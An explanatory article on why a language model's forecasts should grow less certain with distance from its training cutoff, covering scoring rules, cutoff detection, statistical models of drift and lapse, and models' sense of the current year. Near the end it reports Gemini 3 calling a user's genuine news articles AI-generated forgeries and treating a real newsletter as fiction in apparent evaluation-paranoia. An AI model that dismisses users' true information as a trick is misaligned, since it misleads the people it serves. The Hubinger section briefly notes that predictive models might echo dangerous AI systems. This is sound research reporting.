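# How language-model forecast uncertainty should grow with distance from the training cutoff

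## Which gaps in time separate a model's data from the event it forecasts?

A large language model is trained on documents collected up to some date, called its training cutoff. The developer releases the model some months later and people use it for a year or more, so many of their questions about current affairs concern a period on which the model has little or no data. Forecasting questions widen the gap because they concern events that are still in the user's future. A good forecaster should be less certain the further a question lies beyond its data.

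Suppose a model has a training cutoff at the end of January 2026, and at the end of January 2027 a user asks it whether a certain minister will still hold office at the end of March. The time since cutoff is the twelve months from the cutoff to the question date, when the user wants the forecast. The forecast horizon is the two months from the question date to the resolution date, when the answer becomes known. Only the horizon is apparent from the question. A political reporter would face only those two months of uncertainty, because she knows who holds office on the question date. The model's latest news of the minister will be fourteen months old when the question resolves, so its uncertainty should reflect all fourteen months.

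The minister may have resigned the previous spring, after the model's cutoff. A model that reasons "ministers seldom fall within two months" and answers 95% has made the frozen-world assumption, which is that nothing changed between the cutoff and the question date. The forecast must cover fourteen months: the twelve since the cutoff and the two in the question. A departure is several times more likely over fourteen months than over two, and how many times depends on how often ministers leave. A model that is mistaken about today's date cannot correctly calculate the twelve-month gap.

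A search tool can shorten the total gap. If the model retrieves a newspaper from last week that names the minister, the total gap is little more than the horizon. If the newest article it finds on the minister is from the end of June 2026, the total gap is nine months.

### Getting a forecast out of a model, and scoring it

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A researcher can ask for a reply that begins with "Yes" or "No" and compute the forecast from the probabilities of those two tokens. If "Yes" has probability 0.56 and "No" 0.14, with the rest spread over other tokens, the implied forecast is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14), or 80%. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) treats the cutoff as an opportunity for this kind of work, because researchers can compare a model's output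 distributions with events that were not in its training data.

The simpler way is to ask the model to write a percentage, usually after some reasoning. This works with any chat product, including those that hide token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities. For a quantity, such as next March's inflation rate, the natural forecast is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true figure with, say, 90% probability and that widens as uncertainty grows.

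Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of ten officials will resign. It gives five of them a 90% chance, and three resign. It gives the other five a 30% chance, and one resigns. Its average forecast was 75% for the four who resigned and 50% for the six who did not, so it discriminates to some extent. However, its probabilities were too high in both groups, since 60% of the first group and 20% of the second resigned. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between forecast and observed frequency, weighting each group by its size: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

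The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Over the ten resignations the model's mean score is 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. The model can tell more likely resignations from less likely ones, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit. If it had said 60% and 20% for the same two groups, it would have scored 0.20. The matching check for intervals is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth. If only seventy of a hundred 90% intervals contain it, the intervals are too narrow.

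Judging forecasters by calibration alone can rank a less informed forecaster above a better informed one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal the base rate of 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one front-runner in five wins where the forecasts implied one in ten, but has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). Similarly, a model could stay calibrated at any distance from its data by ignoring everything specific it had learned and giving base rates, provided those rates held steady.

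Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* expects a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for even-odds questions and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. So if questions about later months have base rates closer to 50%, the average Brier score will rise with time since the cutoff even if the model is no worse at forecasting. A comparison across months therefore needs a similar mix of questions in each month, or a baseline scored on the same mix.

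### Why the cutoff is only approximate

All of this assumes we know when the model's data ends. Developers usually publish a cutoff date, but it is less precise than it looks. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports that the company's web crawl ran to about May 2026 and that some training data arrived as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model went on sale in Europe. The August data may well be worked examples by hired professionals, or text generated by other models, and contain no news. Still, the crawl dates suggest that the model's data does not end sharply on 30 April.

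Training data also covers the last few months before the cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years. A crawl that ends in July contains a lot about the previous year but little about June. To account for this, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives July 2025 and February 2025 for that model. The gap varies between models. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers a model released in September 2026, both dates are June 2026.

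Even when a model's training data includes recent text, most of its text on a subject may describe an earlier state of affairs. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge actually matches. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured which month's versions a model predicted best. Three models trained only on the Pile, a dataset with extra copies of Wikipedia as of March 2020, matched March 2020, as expected. RedPajamas best predicted the versions from mid-2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its data were pre-2023 versions from years of web crawls, and the filters that remove duplicates had missed near-copies. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current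 Year?* (2026) applies the method to five further models.

Training after the main run also blurs the cutoff date, because developers tune the model on people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings can carry newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff, according to Paleka and colleagues. Others give only a year, as *TiEBe* (2025) notes for several Qwen and Sabiá models, which leaves the total gap uncertain by up to twelve months. Evaluators mostly use whatever dates are available. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) applies a single dividing date of 1 May 2026 to nine current models, though three have a stated cutoff of June, and presents the puzzles from after that date as only a useful check.

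Paleka and colleagues give a possible example of a model having data from after its stated cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added a line to its instructions giving its knowledge cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, at a summit in San Francisco. News of the date came out only on 8 November. The researchers do not treat this as proof, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the most likely day. If the answer did come from later data, the model's ordinary answers had not revealed that data.

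Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* to detect models' training cutoffs. From some 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, they wrote 1,713 questions, about seven for each week, keeping only those whose answers nobody could have reliably predicted (who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, for instance). A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for points where the average dropped abruptly. The detected cutoffs often differ from those the developers state, sometimes by most of a year, and the cutoffs given in models' own answers can be even further off.

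| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
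| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Many models show two drops. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops correspond to separate phases of training, which may be right for some models. But in their results, eleven models from nine developers first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point. Harder questions from that month on, or a change in what was available on the web, would produce the same pattern. The last drop is probably the better indicator of when the training data ends.

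Refusals complicate even that one. A model that has learned to decline questions about later events scores the same as a model that has no information about them. GPT-4o's single drop falls on 29 October 2023, which closely matches its stated cutoff, but the model declines 99% of the questions after that date. The Biden–Xi exchange suggests that it may have been able to answer some of them.

An error in the stated cutoff changes the gap by the same amount. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge seems to fade ten months before its stated cutoff; the same discrepancy in the minister's case would turn a total gap of fourteen months into twenty-four. If a model's knowledge instead extends past its stated cutoff, the test is too easy because some of the "forecasts" are recall. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months' buffer after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.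 The release date is a firm upper limit on the model's knowledge as long as nobody later adds news to its standing instructions. The two rules are converging because the time from stated cutoff to first release has shrunk, from seven months for GPT-4o to two or three for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Predictors in place of agents

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using powerful language models purely as predictors, rather than as agents that pursue goals by acting in the world. A user gives the model the opening of a document that would exist only under certain conditions, such as a 2050 page from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and the model predicts the rest. The prediction is only as good as the model's probabilities about times beyond its data, and Hubinger and colleagues doubted that models of the time had any worth using.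 Their best guess was that a model given a future date predicts a "counterfactual present", in which someone writes the text now and passes it off as later. One OpenAI model of that period often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. It could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept it when dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues are undecided about whether predicting the real future or a counterfactual present is safer. The real future may contain dangerous AI systems, whose writings a faithful predictor would reproduce. But a full solution to the alignment problem is very unlikely to appear in the present, so a model given one with a present date might attribute it to a malign superintelligence.

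## How fast should uncertainty grow in theory?

How quickly a forecaster should lose confidence depends on the question. A year of missing news should leave it much less sure of a share price, somewhat less sure of the unemployment rate and no less sure of the boiling point of water. Statisticians worked out the main cases long before language models existed, usually assuming data up to the day of the forecast. Their formulas also work for a model with old data if the forecast horizon is measured from the training cutoff to the date being forecast.

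### Splitting the variance at the question date

The usual measure of uncertainty is variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Suppose a well-informed reporter makes her own forecast on the question date. Seen from the training cutoff, the variance of the outcome has two parts. One is the variance the reporter would still face, averaged over the situations she might find. The other is the variance of her forecast, which depends on what has happened since the cutoff. If Y is the outcome and S is the state of the world on the question date, then

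Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]),

where E means an average and every term takes the data up to the cutoff as given. The frozen-world assumption amounts to dropping the second term.

For a yes/no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the expected Brier score of the correct forecast and is highest at 50%. In the previous section's minister example, suppose that twelve months have passed since the cutoff, the horizon is two months, and holders of the post leave at a constant rate after four years on average. There is then a 22% chance that the minister has already left by the question date. The reporter forecasts 0% if the minister has left and 96% otherwise. Without information from after the cutoff, the model should forecast 0.78 × 0.96, or 75%. The variance of the outcome is 0.189, of which the reporter's remaining uncertainty accounts for 0.030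 and the missing year for 0.159. So 84% of the model's uncertainty should come from the year between the cutoff and the question date, which the question does not mention.

Dietze (2017), in *Prediction in ecology*, divides the variance further, into uncertainty about the present state, outside influences, and the forecasting model's parameters, plus random error at each step. Only uncertainty about the present state is multiplied at each step by the square of how sensitive the next state is to the current one. If that sensitivity is above one, this uncertainty grows exponentially, as it does in weather forecasting, which is why meteorologists put so much effort into measuring today's atmosphere. If the sensitivity is below one, this uncertainty shrinks and the other sources come to dominate. Dietze thinks this is the case in most ecological systems.

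### Quantities that drift and quantities that return

A sensitivity of exactly one gives the random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. Share prices and exchange rates come close to this. The variances of the steps add up, so after *l* steps the forecast error has variance *l*σ², where σ² is the variance of one step. Cryer and Chan's textbook chapter *Forecasting* derives this result and shows that the variance has no upper limit. The width of a prediction interval depends on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so the interval widens with the square root of time. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Prediction intervals*, give an example with the Dow Jones share index, where the last value is 3,830 and a typical daily error is 22 points. Their 95% interval runs from 3,787 to 3,873 for the next day and from 3,694 to 3,966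 for the tenth day, so it widens by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

Suppose a model's data ended 365 days before the question date and the forecast horizon is 30 days. The total gap is 395 days, so the interval should be √(395/30), or about 3.6 times, as wide as one based on the horizon alone. A 90% interval calculated for 30 days and centred on the last value in the model's data would contain the truth only about 35% of the time. The correction is largest for short horizons. With the same year since the cutoff, the interval should be 19 times as wide as one based on the horizon alone for a forecast one day ahead, but only 1.4 times as wide for a forecast one year ahead.

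Some random walks also have a trend, as when prices rise by a certain amount each month on average, so the centre of the forecast moves along a straight line. If the forecaster has to estimate the trend from *T* past observations, the interval is wider by a further factor of √(1 + *h*/*T*), where *h* is the number of steps ahead. With 24 months of data and a total gap of 14 months, this makes the interval about 26% wider.

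Other quantities tend to return to a long-run average. Unemployment rates and approval ratings are more like this, at least over a few years. The simplest model is the first-order autoregressive process, in which a fraction φ of the current distance from the average carries over to the next period and a new random step is added. The error variance after *l* periods is

σ²(1 − φ^(2*l*)) / (1 − φ²),

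which rises at first and then levels off at the variance of the series itself. Cryer and Chan fit this model to measurements of colour in an industrial process, where φ is 0.57, the average is 74.3 and the last reading is 67. Their forecast is 70.1 for the next reading, 73.9 for the fifth and 74.3 for the tenth. By their formula the standard deviation of the error goes from 5.0 at one step to 5.7 at two and about 6.1 at five, after which it barely changes. A forecaster with stale data on such a series should therefore do two things: move the central forecast back toward the average, and widen the interval to the ordinary spread of the series but no further.

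In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2017) use that ceiling to define when a forecast becomes useless. If the forecast's error variance is no smaller than the variance of the quantity itself, always predicting the average would do as well. They propose statistical tests for the horizon at which this happens.

Old data should widen a model's intervals much more if the quantity drifts than if it returns to its average. For a monthly series forecast two months ahead, twelve months after the cutoff, the right interval is 2.6 times as wide as it would be with current data if the series is a random walk, and 1.7 times as wide if it returns to its average with φ = 0.9. A few years of data often cannot settle which description is right, and a forecaster who picks one and treats it as certain will tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*,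 lists this uncertainty about the model among the main reasons why real intervals miss too often. Ellis, in *Forecast Combination* (2016), reports one study in which forecasters had current data, yet their 95% intervals contained the truth only 71% to 87% of the time.

### Facts that can lapse

Many questions are about facts that change all at once rather than drift, such as who holds a post or whether a law is in force. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) represents such a fact as a series of tenures, each with one correct answer from its start date to its end date. The forecaster needs to estimate the probability that the last known answer has already changed or will change before the resolution date.

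If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance that the fact still holds after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). The rate is one divided by the average tenure, so it is 0.25 a year for a post with an average tenure of four years. The table gives the chance that the last known holder is still in the post, and compares the expected Brier score of that probability with that of a model that always answers 98%.

| Total gap | Chance the fact still holds | Expected Brier score, right probability | Expected Brier score, frozen 98% |
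|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.88 | 0.104 | 0.113 |
| 18 months | 0.69 | 0.215 | 0.301 |
| 36 months | 0.47 | 0.249 | 0.507 |

An answer frozen at 98% carries almost no penalty at six months. The penalty is the square of the distance between the stated and the correct probability, so it grows slowly at first and then quickly. From about 14 months on, the frozen answer scores worse than answering 50% to everything. At 18 months it scores 0.30, even though the last known holder is still by far the most likely answer.

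The rate varies greatly between subjects. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that more than half the information in rapidly changing fields goes out of date within six months. With a half-life of six months, facts last under nine months on average, and a quarter are still true after a year. Applying the same discount for age to everything a model knows would be far too small a correction for these facts and far too large for the height of a mountain. A model has to judge how long each kind of fact usually lasts, and researchers have begun to test this skill directly.

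The forecaster seldom knows the rate exactly, and this changes the shape of the curve. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, start from a forecaster who has watched for *T* years and counted *S* events. They describe what she should believe about the rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers, and average the exponential formula over it. The chance of no event in the next *t* years comes out as

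(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*).

With *S* = 1 and *T* = 4 years, the average rate is still 0.25 a year. The chance that the fact still holds is 0.89 after 6 months, 0.73 after 18 and 0.57 after 36. These values are close to those for a fixed rate at first, but after ten years the chance is 0.29 with the uncertain rate and 0.08 with the fixed one, because a fact that has lasted a long time probably had a low rate all along. More evidence brings the two curves closer, and with ten events in forty years the ten-year chance is 0.11.

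The same thing happens in a mixed collection of facts whose individual rates of change are known. The short-lived facts go out of date first, so the share still true falls quickly in the first year and more slowly later. Extending the rate measured over the first six months to three years will overestimate how many of a model's facts have gone out of date.

Some states of affairs can also come back. A border crossing closes and reopens, and a party loses power and regains it. Suppose the crossing closes at rate *a* when it is open and reopens at rate *b* when it is closed. In the long run it is open for a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time, and a forecast that starts from either state approaches this base rate at the combined speed *a* + *b*:

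chance open = base rate + (starting state − base rate) × e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*),

where the starting state is 1 for open and 0 for closed. Say that it stays open for two years on average and closed for six months, which makes the base rate 80%. If it was open at the cutoff, the chance that it is open six months later is 86%, and after 18 months 80%. If it was closed, the figures are 57% and 78%. By 18 months the last known state hardly matters. The forecast that began at "closed" has passed through 50% on the way, at a little under five months, so the forecaster was least certain then and became more certain afterwards.

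### Events with a deadline

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to questions of the form "will it happen by date T?" If an event has a constant hazard rate, the chance that it happens within time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). At 5% a month, this is 14% at three months, 45% at twelve and 70% at twenty-four. Uncertainty, measured by *p*(1 − *p*), rises from 0.12 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.21. It peaks at about fourteen months, when the probability reaches 50%, and falls to 0.08 after four years because the event has very probably happened by then. Being less confident about later dates would therefore be a mistake after the peak.

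An example from Sevilla and Erdil shows how such a forecast changes with the number of past events used. In mid-2022 they estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. They got 52% using only the date of the most recent one, in 2015. They got 62% using the latest three and 56% using the latest fourteen, which go back to 1906.

The effect of the time since the training cutoff depends on how the question is worded. Suppose an event can happen only once, its hazard is 5% a month, the model's cutoff was twelve months ago, and the question resolves in three months. If the question is whether the event will have happened by the resolution date, all fifteen months count and the probability is 53%. If the question is whether the event will happen in the next three months, and it may already have happened, the probability is only 8%. If the question makes clear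 that the event has not happened yet, as questions on forecasting sites usually do, the probability is 14%, the same as for a forecaster with current data.

Even in that last case, the missing year can be informative. Suppose the forecaster's rate of 5% a month is based on a single event in twenty months. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 13% chance of another within three months. If the question implies that the next twelve months passed without an event, the observation period becomes thirty-two months and the chance falls to 9%. The fact that someone is still asking about the event can itself be evidence that it hasn't happened since the model's cutoff.

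### Why forecasts should move toward the base rate

As information ages, a yes/no forecast should approach the frequency of "yes" among similar questions with the same horizon. The horizon matters because the base rate for "resigns within two years" is higher than for "resigns within two months". Forecasts should not all move toward 50%, because in the conclave example from the previous section the candidates' probabilities would then approach a total of fifty, although only one candidate can become pope.

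A dispute about election forecasts shows why greater uncertainty can move a probability toward 50%. In *Election Predictions as Martingales*, Taleb (2017) treats a forecast as the price of a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if some quantity ends above a threshold. He argues that the more uncertain the quantity is, the closer the price should be to 50% and the less it should move, and that published election forecasts break this rule. He is right that the price should be closer to 50% if the quantity follows a random walk and the threshold is fixed. Suppose a candidate leads by four points and the lead typically moves by two points in a month. The chance of still being ahead is 92% after two months and 70% after fourteen, and it keeps approaching 50% after that.

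*Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (2019), a reply to Taleb, shows that the probability of ending above a threshold need not settle at 50% as volatility rises. It also argues that swings in election forecasts are not evidence of error on their own. The reply is right about the probability. If inflation returns to its average and spends a tenth of its time above 5%, a forecast made very far in advance should put the chance of it being above 5% near 10%. Even a price with no expected gain can have less than a 50% chance of ending above today's level if it moves by percentages, because a few large rises then balance many moderate falls. With enough volatility that chance falls to 31%, and more volatility lowers it further.

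Both sides of that dispute agree that a rational forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one. If a forecaster says 30% today but expects to say 40% on average tomorrow, she already has grounds to say 40%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*) and movement by the sum of the squared changes in *p*. They prove that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she moves to 0% and stays there. If it is heads, she moves to 50%, and the second toss takes her to 100% or 0%. Her movement averages 3/16 over the four equally likely sequences,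 which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, because no uncertainty remains after the second toss.

A model with an old cutoff is like the person before the first toss. Its forecast should be the average of all the forecasts it might have made with later news, weighted by how likely each one is. These averages vary less from question to question than the forecasts they combine. For a hundred ministers in the situation described earlier, an informed reporter on the question date would forecast 0% for some and 96% for the rest, while the model should forecast 75% for all of them. Over a large set of questions, a rational forecaster's probabilities should therefore bunch more tightly around the base rates as its information gets older.

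Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, give the exact trade-off. For optimal forecasts,

variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + mean squared error.

The variance of outcomes does not depend on when the forecaster's information ends, so when a calibrated forecaster's mean squared error rises, the variance of its forecasts must fall by the same amount. For yes/no questions, the mean squared error is the Brier score. If 40% of a set of questions resolve "yes", the variance of outcomes is 0.24. A calibrated forecaster with fresh news and a Brier score of 0.10 will have forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.37. If stale news raises the score to 0.20, the standard deviation should drop to 0.20. At a score of 0.24, every forecast is 40%. If a model's Brier score gets worse with time since the cutoff but its forecasts stay equally spread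 out, the model has become overconfident.

Part of this can be tested before any outcome is known. Patton and Timmermann compare forecasts of the same quantity made at different distances and check that the more distant ones vary less. They applied their tests to the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of growth and inflation, and found departures from rationality that conventional tests often missed. The mix of questions has to stay the same, as it does when comparing Brier scores across months. Patton and Timmermann point out that forecasts would pass the variance check if they were consistent with each other but unrelated to the real series.

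People do not fully meet the standard either. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. In their framework, excess movement means that beliefs tend to fall back toward 50%, as they would if forecasters overreacted to news or forgot what they had known. On Betfair, a betting exchange, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

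### Schedules, constants and shocks

The constant-rate formula fails for anything that changes on scheduled dates. Suppose a governor began a four-year term in January 2025, the training cutoff is the end of January 2026, and the question resolves fourteen months later. Only death, resignation or removal could have ended the governorship by then. If the combined chance of these is 2% a year, the governor has about a 98% chance of still being in office. The formula, with an average tenure of four years, gives 75%, which is too low. When the term ends, the chance of a change jumps within a single day, so just after that day a smooth curve overstates the chance that the governor is still in office.

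Scheduled events also limit the total gap. A model whose data ends in January 2026 should be as certain about who won a November 2026 election when asked in 2030 as when asked in 2027. The resolution date is the same in both cases, and nothing later can change the result.

Uncertainty may not grow at all when a quantity follows a regular cycle. Cryer and Chan fit a fixed seasonal curve to monthly temperatures up to December 1975 and forecast 68.3°F for June 1976, with 95% limits of about 61°F and 76°F. Their model has the same error variance at every distance, so the interval for June 1977 is identical. Chatfield describes a related method for seasonal series in which the interval is widest near the seasonal peak, so a later month can have a narrower interval than an earlier one. Physical constants and settled historical facts are the limiting case because they do not change. A language model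 may recall them incorrectly, but the passage of time adds no further uncertainty.

Rare shocks are harder to account for, because the data contain few or none of them. Chatfield lists a changing environment and uncertainty about the model among the reasons why errors on new data exceed those on past data. A forecaster who fits a rate to twenty years without a shock will get zero, and so will be certain that the next year will have none either. Laplace's rule of succession, the traditional remedy, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Sevilla and Erdil show that the result then depends on the length chosen for a trial, which is arbitrary. If a region has had no earthquake in ten years, the rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next ten years when a trial is a decade, and 48% when a trial is a year. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%. They recommend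 using that limit, which gives 1/(1 + *t*/*T*) as the chance that something that has not happened in *T* years will not happen in the next *t*.

For an arrangement that has lasted twenty years without interruption, this formula gives a 5.5% chance of a break within fourteen months, which is at least a reason not to be 100% sure that it will continue. But the formula still counts an imaginary event, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it is a poor guide when there is good reason to think the event is rare and the record is short. For example, it gives a ten-year-old treaty a 50% chance of collapsing in its second decade, but the treaty's age alone doesn't justify that estimate.

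A single shock can also affect many questions at once. A war or financial crisis that begins after the cutoff can make a model's answers about ministers, prices and budgets wrong in the same month. Given the information available at the cutoff, a hundred governments might each have had a 75% chance of surviving the year, and a shared shock could still bring down half of them. An evaluator who treats those outcomes as a hundred independent tests will overestimate how much evidence they provide about the model's calibration.

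## What date does a model take the present to be?

The formulas in the previous section take the length of the gap as an input. A model that knows its cutoff but not today's date cannot work out that length for questions like "Who is the current minister?" or "Will she resign in the next two months?" If the question names a calendar date, the model can work it out without today's date. For example, if a user asks whether the minister will be in office on 31 March 2027, a model with data to the end of January 2026 can count fourteen months. Today's date still matters if the question implies something about the time in between, such as that she has not resigned yet.

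In the main phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token of documents written before the cutoff, which does not teach it that time has passed since then. In data that ends in January 2026, a sentence about 2027 is a plan, a forecast or fiction, so the model learns to continue it in the future tense. The data contains no news reports from 2027, so treating the end of the data as the present does not raise the training loss. This assumption becomes an error only when the model is in use, because every question then comes from after the cutoff.

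Most training documents were written long before the cutoff, so if a text contains no clue to its date, the model's best estimate is some years before the cutoff.

### The year implied by verbs and the year a model states

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford measured a model's assumed year in two ways. The first uses verb tense. They prompted models with "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and compared the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". The implied current year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more probable.

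On 13 base models, which have not yet been tuned to act as assistants, the year implied by the tense method was on average 0.85 years from the year in which the training data ended. It was too early for eight models, exact for four and too late for one. On the same models, the Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues missed by 2.71 years on average, though that method estimates the effective cutoff, which can be earlier than the end of the data. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense method's average error only to 0.75 years. Over half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose implied date was January 2029, five years after its data ended.

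The tense pattern seems to come directly from the training text. The developers of OLMo2 publish its training data, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each year occurs with each tense. The text from the first of the two main training stages implies a current year of 2017 or 2020, depending on the counting method, and the text from the second implies 2023 or 2024. The current year implied by the two OLMo2 models also became later, moving from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

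The second measure is to ask the model what year it is. The researchers used ten prompts that did this directly or indirectly, for example by requesting a story that opens with the current year. After the main training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of fifteen years across prompts. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time, which was the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added a constant to every year in the conversations, the model's answer shifted by the same amount. So fine-tuning taught the model to give one consistent answer, and the years in the conversations largely determined that answer. The data ran to December 2023, so hardly anyone can have used the finished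 model in 2023.

A third probe tested models on the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. The base versions of OLMo2 gave the answer that was current at the cutoff for only 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the time. An older answer adds to the gap because the model starts from a fact that had already lapsed before the cutoff, for example by taking the minister before last to be the latest one.

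### Attempts to move the date

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change the year the model takes the present to be. In one method, they added a line to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the conversation) giving a target year as the current year. They tested this method with 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, and the other methods with eight between 1988 and 2223. All the results in this table are for versions of OLMo2-1B.

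| Method | Stated year | Year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt, after fine-tuning with such prompts | correct for 94.6% of targets | correct for 1.7% of targets |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years | within one year for all eight | exact for one of eight |
| Editing the model's weights to change the stated year | exact for all eight | stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
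| Editing the weights to change verb tense | stayed at 2022 or 2023 | within six years for all eight |

No method moved both years reliably. A partial explanation is that the two years depend on different computations. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the last token of the year, that controls the tense of the next verb, but they found no consistent location for the answer to the direct question.

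The 1.7% match rate, or six target years out of 351, makes the problem look worse than it is for everyday use. The tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so the model could match only twelve targets, and it matched half of them. A deployed model needs to place the present only one to three years past its cutoff, not in a distant year such as 1900. Larger models gave mixed results. With the year in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated every target correctly, but the 27B model matched 53% of targets in tense and the 9B model only 1%.

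None of these tests measures forecasting. A model's choice of verb after "In 2027 there" doesn't give its probability that a minister has left office, and a model that reasons step by step can subtract one date from another whichever tense it prefers. The tense measure is also narrow. When the researchers replaced the year with a named event, such as the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, OLMo2 preferred the past tense throughout, even for events that were still to come. The results do show that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the rest of a model's output has adjusted to that year.

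### Real news taken for fiction

A model can also reject the date in its prompt. The training data for Google's Gemini 3 ran only through 2024. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it the date during early testing on 17 November 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model called them AI-generated fakes and listed supposed signs of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologised once it had access to current information.

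A model should expect its users to be writing months or years after its data ends, so the claim that it was November 2025 needed very little proof, though some suspicion was reasonable because a user can forge a news article. Documents dated past the cutoff almost always describe an imagined or predicted future in the training data, but most of the ones a model sees in use are simply recent. The older OpenAI model that rejected newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 seems to have made the same mistake.

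*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes similar behaviour during ordinary work. Its author was using Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI, and the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summaries that Google shows users, the model treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction. One reason it gave was that the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, which it took to be an invented model.

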